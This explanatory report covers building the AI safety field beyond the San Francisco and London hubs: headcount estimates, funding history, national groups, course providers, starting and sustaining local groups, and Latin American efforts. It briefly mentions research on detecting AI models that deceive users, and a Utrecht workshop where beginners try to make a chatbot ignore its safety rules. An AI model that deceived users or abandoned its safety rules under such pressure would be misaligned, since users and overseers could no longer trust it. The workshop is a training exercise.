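# Building the AI safety field outside the main research hubs: national groups, grassroots campaigns, funding and careers

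## What field-building is and where AI safety work is concentrated

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Some people in the field do technical research, such as studying how to tell whether an AI model is deceiving its users. Others work on laws, standards and international agreements. Field-building means recruiting, training, connecting and supporting these people, rather than doing the research or policy work itself. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists courses, research fellowships, conferences, student groups, shared offices, popular videos and grantmaking as examples.

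Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help its users break into computer systems. A researcher designs the test that measures how much the model helps, and a policy specialist drafts the rule that requires the company to run the test before release. A field-builder helped both of them enter the field. She ran the evening course where the researcher first learned about AI safety, and she introduced the policy specialist to the official who later hired him.

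Some direct work on AI safety also builds the field. A professor who does safety research also trains doctoral students, and a draft law can teach people about the problem. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks that SB-1047, a Californian AI bill, probably introduced many policymakers to the main questions of AI governance.

The usual argument for field-building is that it multiplies effort. Someone who helps ten people into the work can claim a share of what all ten go on to do. The size of that share depends on the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the help, which is hard to establish. 80,000 Hours ranks field-building among the most important careers in AI safety, but it is a field-building organisation itself, so it is recommending the kind of work it does.

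### How many people work on AI safety

The best public estimate of the AI safety field's size is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. He put about 600 FTEs in technical research and about 500 in everything else, chiefly policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, he had estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in other work.

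McAleese listed technical and non-technical organisations in separate spreadsheets, with a founding year and a staff estimate for each. He found the organisations with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool from Google, and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Where only part of a non-technical organisation worked on AI safety, he guessed the fraction. A curve fitted to the technical list since 2010 rises by 21% a year, but 80,000 Hours believes the AI industry is growing even faster, in both money and staff.

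The total covers people employed at organisations McAleese could identify as working on AI safety. A commenter who does technical safety research at a university objected that many people work on the problem without using the label or belonging to such an organisation, and McAleese agreed that his figure is only a proxy. Conference papers support the objection, since only about one in six safety papers accepted in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

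McAleese's list also overcounts in places. It puts the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 FTEs, but an employee there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work belonged in the count. Apart Research, a research and training organisation, appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The list also gives 10 staff to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutes that, by another account, has none.

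Figures from a single training provider suggest that the undercount is the larger problem. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and that nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 people, BlueDot's former students would make up almost all of it. Either the field is much larger than McAleese's total or BlueDot defines safety roles broadly, and probably both are true. The 1,100 figure is better read as a minimum for 2025 than as a midpoint.

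Organisations outside the main centres are especially easy to miss. One reader asked why the list left out the policy groups Good Ancestors (Australia), Pour Demain (Switzerland) and the Centre for Future Generations (Belgium). McAleese answered that he had never come across the organisations readers named. The list also includes few field-builders. It omits BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and the AI safety groups of Hungary, Poland and Mexico.

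For a newer count, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, paid a contractor in spring 2026 to find every organisation in the field and record or estimate its headcount and yearly spending. The contractor's *AI safety ecosystem research notes* leave the totals to a formal report that MATS was expected to publish later in the year, but they show why any total will be imprecise. One man appeared in a senior position at four organisations, because funders often take advisory or leadership roles in what they fund. Contractors, including the author, were not listed under any organisation. Some organisations work only partly on AI safety, such as Non-Trivial, a research programme for young people that also covers biosecurity, climate and global health. The contractor estimates that only 10 to 25% of its money and effort goes to participants working on AI risk,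 so whoever does the count has to decide how many of its employees to include.

### Where they work, and why there

A hub is a city where many AI safety employers, funders and events are close together. The San Francisco Bay Area and London are the most important. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the places with most of the talent, with Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge as honourable mentions.

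Numbers by city are scarce. In a LessWrong thread, *Alignment related jobs outside of London SF*, a participant counted the AI safety and policy vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board in 2024 or earlier. Of 112 roles, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and the other 35 were remote or in other cities. The count covers vacancies rather than existing staff, and only those 80,000 Hours chose to list, but selection alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Public-sector hiring is concentrated in London, where the UK AI Security Institute accounted for 215 of the 386 government and other public-sector vacancies on the same board between March 2023 and March 2026. It is the best known of the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems or study their risks.

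AI safety work is concentrated in a few hubs largely because employers had their own reasons to be there. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, and a safety researcher who wants to work at one of them usually has to live nearby. Similarly, people who advise governments work near officials and legislators. GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, opened a London office in 2025, where it tried out co-working space and networking events, and its *Annual Report 2025* announces a larger presence in Washington for 2026.

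Mentors are the scarcer resource. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the field has too few senior researchers who can supervise beginners. Employers therefore hire very selectively, and promising candidates never get in. The pressure is growing. According to 80,000 Hours, two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will pass through AI safety research fellowships in 2026. With so many juniors competing for the attention of a few hundred experienced people, it helps to work in the same building as them. Remote places exist, but the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, had one fully remote summer fellow in the year before the job-board count and said it preferred people who could come to its office.

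People also get funding and introductions through personal contact. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, helped run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland during his physics doctorate. He credits a 2022 workshop in Berkeley with bringing him from Australia and putting him in touch with leading researchers and funders. He is one person and his career went unusually well, but the route is familiar in the field. People join a local group, are invited to California, and then get a job among the people they met there.

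Once a hub exists, it tends to keep growing. Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London house young organisations, visiting researchers and events, which gives newcomers a reason to choose the same city. A city without such an office has trouble gathering people, and without people it is hard to justify the rent. *There should be more AI safety hubs* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. The concentration mostly disadvantages mid-career professionals with families and mortgages, who cannot move as easily as new graduates. The post also acknowledges that the concentration may be worthwhile, since a new office elsewhere could draw people away from places where they would do better work.

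### From effective altruism to a separate field

Many of the first AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. From the early 2010s, EA members founded discussion groups at universities and in cities, and a growing number of members came to see advanced AI as one of the most serious threats to humanity's future. 80,000 Hours estimated that only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing this threat in 2017.

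In 2023, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people who worked on such risks or seemed likely to. More than 60% named a field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of career. University groups were the most common answer, given by a quarter of respondents. These percentages probably overstate the influence of field-building, because Coefficient Giving had funded many of the projects and found some of its respondents through them.

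Groups devoted to AI safety alone began to split off in 2022. *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the announcement of a Harvard AI Safety Team in June of that year, an account of how students set up a similar group at Oxford in September, and the launch of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative in December.

Money was plentiful for most of that year. Besides Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, the movement had another very rich backer in Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year, with AI safety among its priorities. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next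 day. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Organisations that had planned around the money had to find other funding or shrink. By August 2023 the Forum had a post by the researcher John Wentworth titled "Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now". McAleese's list may reflect the loss of funding. It has 14 technical organisations founded in 2022, ten in 2023 and 15 in 2024, though the numbers are small and some of the founding years are rough. The scandal also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, and during 2023 organisers debated on the Forum how closely AI safety recruiting should stay tied to the wider movement.

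Public interest grew at almost the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. Policy and advocacy organisations multiplied, and 20 of the 45 non-technical organisations on McAleese's list date from 2023 or later. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to the new language models but doubts that it would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruiting. How to divide the credit remains a matter of judgement, because nobody can test how the field would have developed without the student groups. Before 2023 many people came to AI safety through effective altruism,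 but newcomers now more often encounter the subject directly.

### National groups and grassroots campaigns

National groups are one of two kinds of organisation that spread beyond the hubs in these years. Each does AI safety field-building in one country, usually through courses, events and career advice, mostly for students and professionals who might one day do the work themselves. The Forum index gives a rough idea of how quickly these groups spread. AI Safety Bulgaria announced itself in March 2024, a Dutch group was looking for its founding director a year later, and a Latin American network started in June 2025. By 2026 AI Safety Hungary was hiring an operations lead, AI Safety Poland was publishing quarterly updates, and AI Safety México had run two sites for hackathons, short events where teams build or test something together. European organisers have held monthly coordination calls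 since late 2024.

A grassroots campaign tries to change AI policy through public pressure, including protests, petitions and letters to elected representatives. It is aimed more at voters and politicians than at future researchers, and people can join in their spare time. The best-known example is PauseAI, founded in 2023. Its central demand is a pause in developing the most capable AI systems, usually proposed as an international agreement. Such campaigns often work through chapters, which are national or local branches that share the campaign's name and demands. Here, "campaigners" means the people in these organisations, and "researchers" means people who put technical or policy research first and mostly address experts, companies and officials. On McAleese's list, advocacy organisations of all kinds employ 79 of the 489 non-technical FTEs, including 20 at PauseAI. Staff numbers understate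 the size of a grassroots campaign more than that of a research institute, because volunteers do so much of the campaign's work.

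## Deciding whether a place needs its own group, and starting one

Anyone who proposes an AI safety group in a new city or country is likely to hear that newcomers can take BlueDot Impact's courses instead. The courses are free and online, students work through the material in cohorts, and people can apply from anywhere. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken one, counting its biosecurity course. On this view, a new group would spend its first year building a worse version of these courses.

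Gergő Gáspár, then director of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), replied to this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. He had heard it from grantmakers and experienced field-builders, and he thought it discouraged people from starting useful groups. He rejected the idea that BlueDot's teaching makes other teaching unnecessary. He had no complaint about BlueDot itself, and he agreed that most people should usually send newcomers there unless a local group can serve them well. BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, commented that he agreed with much of this and would welcome a rival that pushed BlueDot to improve.

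Gáspár had a stake in the answer. Six days earlier, ENAIS had published *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)*, an advertisement for someone to start a Dutch national group. The advertisement also mentions talks with funders about starting groups in other countries.

### Whether BlueDot's courses are enough

Gáspár pointed out that BlueDot turns many people away. In March 2025 it was accepting 47% of applicants to its governance course, 28% to its alignment course, which covers how to make AI systems do what people intend, 27% to a course on the economics of advanced AI, and perhaps 60 to 70% to a five-day introduction. The governance and alignment courses lasted twelve weeks and started about once every three months, so someone who missed a deadline could wait a long time. Some of these people took AI Safety Hungary's online course instead. A BlueDot employee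 told Gáspár that he, too, knew promising people BlueDot had rejected. Many of them wrote weak applications, and some got in on their third or fourth attempt.

The wait for a course is now shorter. BlueDot has run courses monthly since 2025, and by early 2026 its governance course took either five days or five part-time weeks. BlueDot's page doesn't list a current acceptance rate, so it is unclear whether the alignment course still rejects most applicants. The old rates are also weaker evidence for local courses than they seem, because a rejection supports the case only if the applicant would have gone on to do useful work. Gáspár knew a few such people but had no figures.

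He put BlueDot's 2024 participants at about 2,500 and reported a stretch goal of 10,000 for 2025. BlueDot Impact gives 3,500 for 2024, perhaps because it counts courses he left out. Its yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 4,800. If the total is now a little over 10,000, BlueDot has taught somewhat more than 5,000 people since the end of 2024 and probably missed its 2025 goal by a wide margin. Its budget and staff have grown much faster than its participant numbers. Erwan described a team of six in his comment on Gáspár's post, and BlueDot now has 20 staff and plans to employ 50 people within a year. It has raised $71 million in total and awarded $12.6 million in grants, and it also runs in-person programmes.

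A provider of that size can spend less per student, because it can write a curriculum once and spread the work of handling applications over thousands of students. Local groups can share some of this work too. AI Safety Collab (AIS Collab) is a volunteer project that handles course administration for local groups, which teach their own students. AI Safety Bergen, in Norway, describes itself as one of its local chapters. By March 2025, AIS Collab had served about 400 participants for the price of a premium Zoom account, though that price leaves out the volunteers' time, which they could have spent on something else. Gáspár thought AIS Collab was more cost-effective than BlueDot but had a much smaller effect, and he would have kept BlueDot if he had to choose.

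Funders have their own reason to prefer one large organisation. A commenter on Gáspár's post pointed out that a grant costs the funder staff time as well as money. If V is the value a grant produces, M the money and T the cost of the time spent assessing it, then the value per dollar of total cost is

V / (M + T) = (V / M) / (1 + T / M).

Suppose assessing any grant takes $5,000 of staff time. For a $20,000 grant to a local group, T / M is 0.25, so the group has to achieve 25% more per dollar than it would if the funder's time were free. For a $5 million grant, the penalty is 0.1%. In practice, large grants take longer to assess, but the penalty still falls mostly on small groups.

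Cost per student matters more if the field needs more students, and Gáspár argued that it does. The largest conference on existential risk from AI had drawn about 1,000 people, compared with some 25,000 at the biggest neuroscience conferences. He believed that with good local organisations, Texas alone could produce 10,000 course graduates. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* estimates that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and that 100,000 will be needed by 2030. About one in seven of BlueDot's former students holds a full-time safety role, according to 80,000 Hours' figures. At that rate, filling the gap would take nearly 700,000 students, far more than any existing provider could teach.

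But there are not 98,000 vacancies for them. Employers already have more junior applicants than they can supervise, and another introductory course could simply add more. A researcher who commented on Gáspár's post thought money was the tighter constraint. He added that AI safety, apart from governance, is not a local problem, and that people would do better to look for work nobody is doing than to copy an existing organisation in a new place. He thought informal meetups could meet the social need.

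BlueDot's teaching is generally better than a local group's, especially for experienced professionals. Gáspár advised student organisers who are new to the subject not to put someone over 30 into a course where everyone else is an undergraduate. He thought a local course suits such a person only if the organiser can give good career advice, the teaching is competent and other members have similar backgrounds. A student who hears about the group from a friend may forgive a rougher course, and some people dislike learning online altogether.

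### What a local group can add

A local group therefore has to be useful mainly for what it does besides teaching introductory material. It can help its members find jobs, introduce them to each other and give them a place to work. In Brussels, for example, a competent organiser could explain which offices deal with AI and whom to approach. Gáspár wrote that nobody there had the job of helping newcomers into policy work, although Talos, a fellowship programme, brought early-career people to the city from elsewhere.

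A shared office in Amsterdam that EA Netherlands, the country's effective altruism group, ran is an example of what such introductions can lead to. Stan van Wingerden met Jesse Hoogland at a conference in London. Hoogland then came to Amsterdam, where the two worked in the office by day and talked in the evenings about founding an organisation. They went on to start Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, with a third colleague. Van Wingerden credits the office with a major role in the collaboration, but this is a single success reported by a beneficiary, and the two had already met before using the office.

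The same reasoning applies to mid-career professionals who cannot move to a hub. *There should be more AI safety hubs* proposes shared offices in other cities, which could house remote employees, independent researchers and new organisations that later hire locally. The post lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal as cities with many technology workers and no such office. It also argues that concentrating the field in a few cities makes it prone to groupthink, and cites the different priorities of British and Californian researchers as a healthy source of debate.

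This is a better argument for offices and jobs than for courses, because BlueDot already reaches anyone with an internet connection. A software engineer in Denver can take a course online but may still have nowhere to work afterwards. But an office is expensive and hard to set up well, and the people who could do it have other valuable work. One reader suggested asking when a city is ready for an office. He thought Boston's was long overdue, while Seattle should wait until it had more momentum.

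Another objection is that if extremely capable AI is only a few years away, a group that starts now may come too late to matter. Gáspár had some sympathy with this view, but he expected organisers to change their work as that point came closer. They could help newcomers enter the field, coordinate existing organisations, speak to the public, or arrange a conference at short notice after an AI accident had drawn attention to the subject. He argued that they would first need a track record and contacts, and that they would get these by running ordinary courses and events. That is plausible, but a group that wants to be useful within two years would do better with policy briefings for working professionals than with recruiting first-year undergraduates, because the briefings are more likely to have an effect in that time.

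Location matters more than enthusiasm when deciding whether to start a group. A commenter who had run AI Safety ANZ, the group for Australia and New Zealand, and taught for BlueDot expected groups to be most competitive at leading universities and in San Francisco, London, Washington and Brussels. This gives a funder choosing between cities a reason to favour the existing hubs. Elsewhere, the strongest candidates are places with a government worth advising, a university with good researchers or a pool of experienced professionals who will not relocate. A place with none of these may need only a monthly meetup and a link to BlueDot.

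Starting a group can also benefit the organiser. Gáspár argued that organisers learn skills and build a reputation, which matters in a field where established jobs are hard to get. He conceded that someone set on research would gain less, and that a person with an offer from a strong organisation should probably take it.

### How groups begin

BlueDot Impact itself began as a local group. It dates its start to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, and Gáspár traces it to Cambridge's effective altruism group. It became a separate organisation in 2022, when 400 people took its first AI safety course. BlueDot would not exist if its organisers had instead sent everyone to the best course then available.

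AI Safety Hungary started in a similar way. Gáspár began by organising an effective altruism group at a university, which grew into a city group and then a national one. His team later started several separate projects, which he doubts it could have done without first running a national group professionally. The original group gave the organisers experience, contacts and an audience before they took on anything harder.

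*A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, a strategy that an organiser in Zurich published in September 2025, generally recommends starting a local group before a national organisation. Switzerland's national effective altruism organisation, according to the strategy, grew out of a local group in Geneva. A former director of the national organisation then came up with the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), which is now called Pivotal and works internationally. A local group costs little and tests whether anyone is interested. If nobody comes, the organiser has chosen the wrong city, has a bad idea or is carrying it out badly, and either of the last two would also make a national organisation fail. The test can mislead in a country where interested people live far apart, with too few in any one city.

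In France, students from the four Écoles normales supérieures, which are highly selective institutions, founded EffiSciences. It worked nationally from the start but concentrated on the students' own campuses. EffiSciences later produced two independent organisations: ML4Good, which runs short residential courses, and CeSIA, a national AI safety centre. One of its co-founders, Siméon Campos, left to start SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk (SCAI, *Siméon Campos*, 2025). ML4Good still considers either an online BlueDot course or a local group's events a suitable first step for applicants (ML4Good, 2026).

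These are the field's success stories, and Gáspár chose several of them to support his case. They show that a local group can grow into something larger, but not how often that happens.

AI Safety Bulgaria did things in the opposite order. In 2024 a few volunteers set up a website and organised online courses for the whole country, and by mid-2025 they were building an in-person network in Sofia. Starting online suits a small country with few interested people in any one place, and it postpones the cost of a venue until the organisers know who their members are.

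Organisers in the Netherlands planned to create a national group by recruiting people for it. In late 2023 the country had several local groups but nobody to coordinate them, so organisers set up a forum, described in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*. They planned small working groups on shared problems, such as what to offer people who had finished an introductory course and how to approach established academics. After the second meeting it was clear that the members had no time for this, so the forum switched to sharing information.

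ENAIS then looked for a paid director to do the coordinating. Seven people co-signed its March 2025 advertisement, including BlueDot's community manager, a co-director of EA Netherlands and the founders of groups in Eindhoven, Tilburg and Rotterdam. The director would support nine local groups, run courses, give career advice and organise events, working 20 to 40 hours a week. A full-time contractor would earn between €45,000 and €78,000 before tax, but ENAIS had not secured the money. It planned either to hold an open hiring round or to help the best candidates raise funds themselves.

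The Netherlands did get national organisations. One is the new Dutch Network for AI Safety, which held a launch event in Amsterdam with BlueDot and EA Netherlands. BlueDot Impact's event page, *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, showed 37 people registered. The other, Safe AI Netherlands, has chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. Its director, Alexander Müller, is a master's student in Groningen and calls the group there the founding chapter. It is unclear whether ENAIS's search led to either organisation, but Safe AI Netherlands seems to have grown out of a local group. The Dutch case is therefore weak evidence for recruiting founders from outside, though the search may have brought useful people together.

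ENAIS tried the same method elsewhere, publishing *Executive Director for AIS France* and *Executive Director for AIS Brussels* in December 2024. The Brussels effort had begun in August, and the following March Gáspár was still describing the gap it was meant to fill. Recruiting a founder requires a suitable person and a willing funder at the same time, and either can drop out while the organisers look for the other.

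In August 2026, the founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub, a local group, proposed recruiting experienced organisers as "Free Agents" to start groups abroad. Each would move to a city for three to six months and set up a group with a local partner, who would own it from the beginning and could draw a competitive local salary. The organiser would do most of the initial work from a shared playbook, then leave and mentor the partner in weekly or fortnightly calls. One organiser could start three or four groups a year. The target for the first year is four working groups, each with at least ten course graduates, events that regularly draw ten people, and five members who have gone on to further fellowships or jobs.

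The proposal cites Singapore and Lisbon as precedents because in both cities an outsider founded the group with local help. Neither case shows that the founder can leave after six months. Lisbon had not run its first fellowship when the proposal appeared, and the author did not report whether the Singapore founder had moved on. A critic replied that new groups depend on local knowledge and contacts, and that veterans could advise them remotely if existing support programmes had more capacity. In August the author was still looking for visitors and choosing cities. By early October 2026 there was no sign that the scheme had sent anyone to a city.

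The plan's possible destinations include seven EU countries with no group listed on an online map of AI safety communities: Cyprus, Estonia, Greece, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta and Romania. The author considers Estonia and Romania the most likely candidates. His plan depends on finding someone there who is willing to run a group, which the map doesn't show.

### The first year

A group can start with one organiser, but it needs a second person early. The founder should look for people who have already shown interest, such as former BlueDot students, members of an effective altruism group or researchers at the local university. BlueDot keeps a spreadsheet of people who want to work on AI safety in particular cities, according to the Free Agency proposal. The roles to fill are mostly practical. The group needs someone to teach, someone to handle applications and rooms, and someone who knows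 the local employers.

Volunteers can do all of this for a while, but the Dutch forum shows how little spare time they may have. ENAIS prioritises hands-on help for organisers who work at least 20 hours a week on their group, or might eventually. It makes an exception for mid-career and senior professionals, because they attract others with similar experience. Students are easier to find and have more free time, but they tend to recruit other students, who then compete for the same junior jobs.

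A new group should run its first course before doing most of the paperwork, because the course shows whether there is an audience. The organisers do not have to write it themselves. AI Safety Amsterdam has offered courses in technical AI safety and AI governance using BlueDot's curriculum, with its own facilitators leading the discussions. The Lisbon group planned to use material from Lens Academy, another online course provider. A new group can therefore combine BlueDot's readings with in-person discussion, so people mostly do not have to choose between the two.

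Participant numbers are usually small. Müller reports at least nine cohorts and more than 100 students in the AI safety course at Safe AI Netherlands, or about eleven students per cohort. Short public events can bring in others. In September 2026 SAIN Utrecht advertised a three-hour workshop in which beginners would try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, followed by an introduction to the group's courses. The workshop required no coding, mathematics or prior knowledge.

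Materials already exist for much of the remaining work. Posts in *Building the field of AI safety* offer a website template from AI Safety Hungary, printable material for stalls, a newsletter that takes ten minutes a month, and an explanation of why every organisation needs a privacy policy. The policy is easy to overlook, but a group holds personal data as soon as someone fills in an application form.

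A group usually needs a legal entity once it wants to receive a grant, rent a room or pay someone, but it can use another organisation's. A fiscal sponsor is a registered organisation that receives and administers money for a project with no legal entity. The project can start quickly and leave much of the accounting to the sponsor, but it has to follow the sponsor's rules and often pays a fee. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) describes how the Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues on AI risk, began this way under the research organisation FAR.AI and then became an independent non-profit. The forum is not a national group, but a new national group can start the same way.

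An employer of record provides a related service by formally employing someone who works on another project. The employee gets a normal contract and payroll, which an individual grant does not provide. EA Sweden supported six people in twelve months through fiscal sponsorship and this service. One of them, the researcher Stefan Schubert, says its help enabled him to get research grants. In a country with an established effective altruism organisation, asking it for this help is probably the quickest way to begin.

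Registration makes more sense when the group expects to last, employ people or sign contracts in its own name. The right form depends on national law. A group with voting members may want an association, while a board controls a foundation. The campaign PauseAI set up its global organisation as a Dutch foundation, or *stichting*. Its *Legal information* gives the registration and tax numbers, a bank account, a named contact, a one-sentence goal and a policy plan for 2024 and 2025. Donors and officials can check details like these before dealing with an unfamiliar organisation.

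A university group may also have to explain where its money comes from. AISIG, the Groningen group, published its reasons for taking a grant from Coefficient Giving, which gave sceptical colleagues specific arguments to respond to. The group noted that academics are wary of commercial and political influence, listed concerns about the funder and its ties to large technology companies, and concluded that it could accept a grant with no conditions attached.

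A group usually doesn't need its own office at first, because it can run a weekly course in a university room, a library or another organisation's workspace. It should rent space only when it already has people who would use it several days a week, such as remote employees and independent researchers. Otherwise it takes on a fixed cost before it has a community, and the organisers have to spend their time raising money for rent.

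Links to other organisations are worth building from the first month, because they require few resources and determine what the group can offer students after the course. Safe AI Netherlands says it has four experienced research supervisors and has worked with the municipality of Westerkwartier on a framework for governing AI. One commenter on Gáspár's post said that opening an AI safety class at a university can bring a surprising amount of respectability. It may also attract researchers and officials whom a small group would struggle to reach alone.

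### What the European network provides

ENAIS's founding announcement described a directory where members across Europe could look for collaborators, colleagues and co-founders, with privacy settings for those who did not want a public profile. Temporary volunteers ran ENAIS, which hoped that one or more permanent staff would later take over and set its direction.

By 2025 ENAIS was supporting organisers directly, with advice for anyone running a city or national group, monthly coordination calls and a newsletter for field-builders. Later that year it ran a more advanced AI policy course called Deep Dive, which small groups could recommend to members who needed more than their introductory one. It went further by advertising for directors in Brussels, France and the Netherlands, trying to create groups rather than wait for them to form.

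The Zurich strategy praises ENAIS but calls for something much larger. It suggests that ENAIS has stayed small because it lacks money and because Europe's national organisations are still too weak to support a strong network. The strategy's models are the Centre for Effective Altruism, which can fund new groups as well as advise them, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. The institute gives each of its local groups about $1,000 a year in basic funding, even in countries with no national organisation. A similar scheme for AI safety would be cheap, and it would let a network support a promising organiser without first raising money for a salary.

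University groups already have something like this. Kairos took over funding them from Coefficient Giving in July 2025, and its Pathfinder Fellowship gives their organisers money and mentors. ENAIS refers student organisers there. No organisation with comparable resources supports national groups in Europe. In March 2025 Gáspár could find almost no local or national AI safety groups run professionally by paid staff. Some have appeared since, including SAIGE (Safe AI Germany), which started in January 2026 as a national research and field-building initiative with an incubator, professional support and events.

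### How groups fail

Founders who do the job well become attractive to employers elsewhere. The Free Agency proposal predicts that capable local organisers will leave for London or San Francisco when they get the chance, and it relies on finding successors. Student groups regularly lose organisers to graduation. If only the founder knows the funders, the lecturers and the passwords, the group can lose all of them in the week the founder leaves.

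Titles in *Building the field of AI safety* show how often groups need new leaders. Zurich AI Safety advertised for one or two directors in September 2025 and for a director again in March 2026. ENAIS sought an executive director in October 2025, and in August 2026 someone asked for help to "(re)start" the group at the University of Pennsylvania. The advertisements don't necessarily mean that a founder left or a group was in trouble, since growing organisations also hire, but the Pennsylvania title suggests that the group there had lapsed.

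There seems to be no published account of a national group closing, but this is poor evidence that national groups survive. A volunteer group can stop meeting without anyone writing about it, whereas a funded organisation has staff and donors who expect an explanation. The documented cases in the wider field involve other kinds of organisation. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington, had shut down by September 2025, and the founder of Coordinal, a small research organisation, published a postmortem in May 2026. Arkose, a field-building organisation, warned in May 2025 that it might close.

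Some groups could do harm before they fail. *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* warned that starting a group was much riskier in Brussels than in most cities because of the city's role in AI policy. The group's organisers sought advice from experienced community builders and local policy professionals before going ahead. An inexperienced group that gives officials bad information, or claims to speak for the whole field, could make them less willing to meet the next group.

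Founders can prepare for their own departure from the start. Two people should know every important contact, the group should own its accounts and documents, and someone other than the founder should run at least one course in the first year. If nobody else will run one, local demand may be weak, and it is better to learn that before signing a lease or hiring anyone.

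## Working where money, institutions and politics are different

The founder of an AI safety group in Amsterdam can register a non-profit, accept an American grant and recommend jobs a short flight away. In Beijing, the same grant would have to go through a structure the authorities accept. Money is easier to receive in São Paulo or Nairobi, but the nearest AI safety employer may be on another continent, and a member who gets an offer there still needs a visa.

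### A Brazilian organiser's warnings

In June 2023 a Brazilian field-builder posted advice on the Effective Altruism Forum for people starting AI safety projects in low- and middle-income countries with practically no AI safety field. He had spent the previous year on Condor Camp, a residential programme for Brazilian university students, and had talked to dozens of people running similar projects around the world. He admitted that these countries differ so much that his advice might not fit any particular one.

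He thought the field had gone through three phases in about a year. Until November 2022, funders readily backed experiments, and capable generalists who knew little about AI safety could lead them. Organisers usually presented the subject as part of protecting future generations, which was hard to do in countries with urgent present-day problems. He preferred to explain how a rare catastrophe makes ordinary problems worse, as Covid did in schooling, health care and economic growth.

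The second phase began when FTX collapsed. Grantmakers became slow and wary, and many projects stopped. He wrote that young people in poorer countries more often help pay their families' bills, and that many feel they have few chances at a career. So some organisers had moved on by the time funding returned a few months later. He also had anecdotal reports from Brazil, India and Mexico of professors and other experts telling newcomers that AI safety was unrigorous and resembled a doomsday cult.

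From March 2023, when a widely reported open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, AI safety became much easier to raise. But officials were now hearing from many groups, so a poor first meeting did more harm, because an official who thought the field-builders were amateurs could work with someone else.

He also worried that successful outreach might backfire. Governments in developing countries tend to see AI as a field where they need to catch up, so a warning about its power could persuade them to build it faster. He had met people who accepted the arguments for AI safety, emigrated to take fellowships and went on to make AI systems more capable. The most talented students might also have found opportunities abroad without any help. One reader replied that the fear of speeding up AI was already somewhat out of date.

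He advised organisers to start with something small and educational, such as teaching a few colleagues, and to ask experienced people for criticism early. They should approach senior decision-makers only once they had a track record and encouraging feedback. He thought founders who wanted to begin by influencing policy were usually making a mistake, but he acknowledged that cautious groups risked missing the period when the public was paying attention.

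### Latin America

Condor Camp recovered from the funding crisis. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* records a grant of $301,197 from 2023. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, later added $652,465. By 2024 the team had run three camps for Brazilian students and an ML4Good course for students from across Latin America.

The team reported its results in *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. It said 4% of alumni held AI safety positions, such as research assistant at GovAI. Another 23% had done some AI safety research, and 25% were working on community building. If the Brazilian camps were each about as large as a later one in South Africa, which took 24 people, 4% would be about three people. At the latest Brazilian camp, 82% of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar outcomes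 without it, though they may have overestimated its effect because they had just enjoyed a free week together.

Two Condor Camp alumni wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and started a class on it at the Brazilian university FGV in Rio de Janeiro. FGV names seven of its students who attended one camp and two earlier participants who came back to help run it. That camp drew heavily on a single selective institution. This makes a lasting student group more likely but reaches few people elsewhere in a very large country. It is unclear whether Condor Camp has run again since November 2024.

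Hackathons are a cheaper way to find interested people. Agustín Covarrubias published a retrospective on a Chilean one in May 2023, according to *Building the field of AI safety*. He later launched Kairos, which now supports university groups, and announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million. His later career is probably the best-known thing to come out of Chile's early AI safety scene, though nobody can tell how much the hackathon contributed to it.

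Brazil held its first AI alignment hackathon in December 2023. In *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology*, the organisers say they wanted to interest students in existential risk, spread the ideas of effective altruism and recruit members for two local groups.

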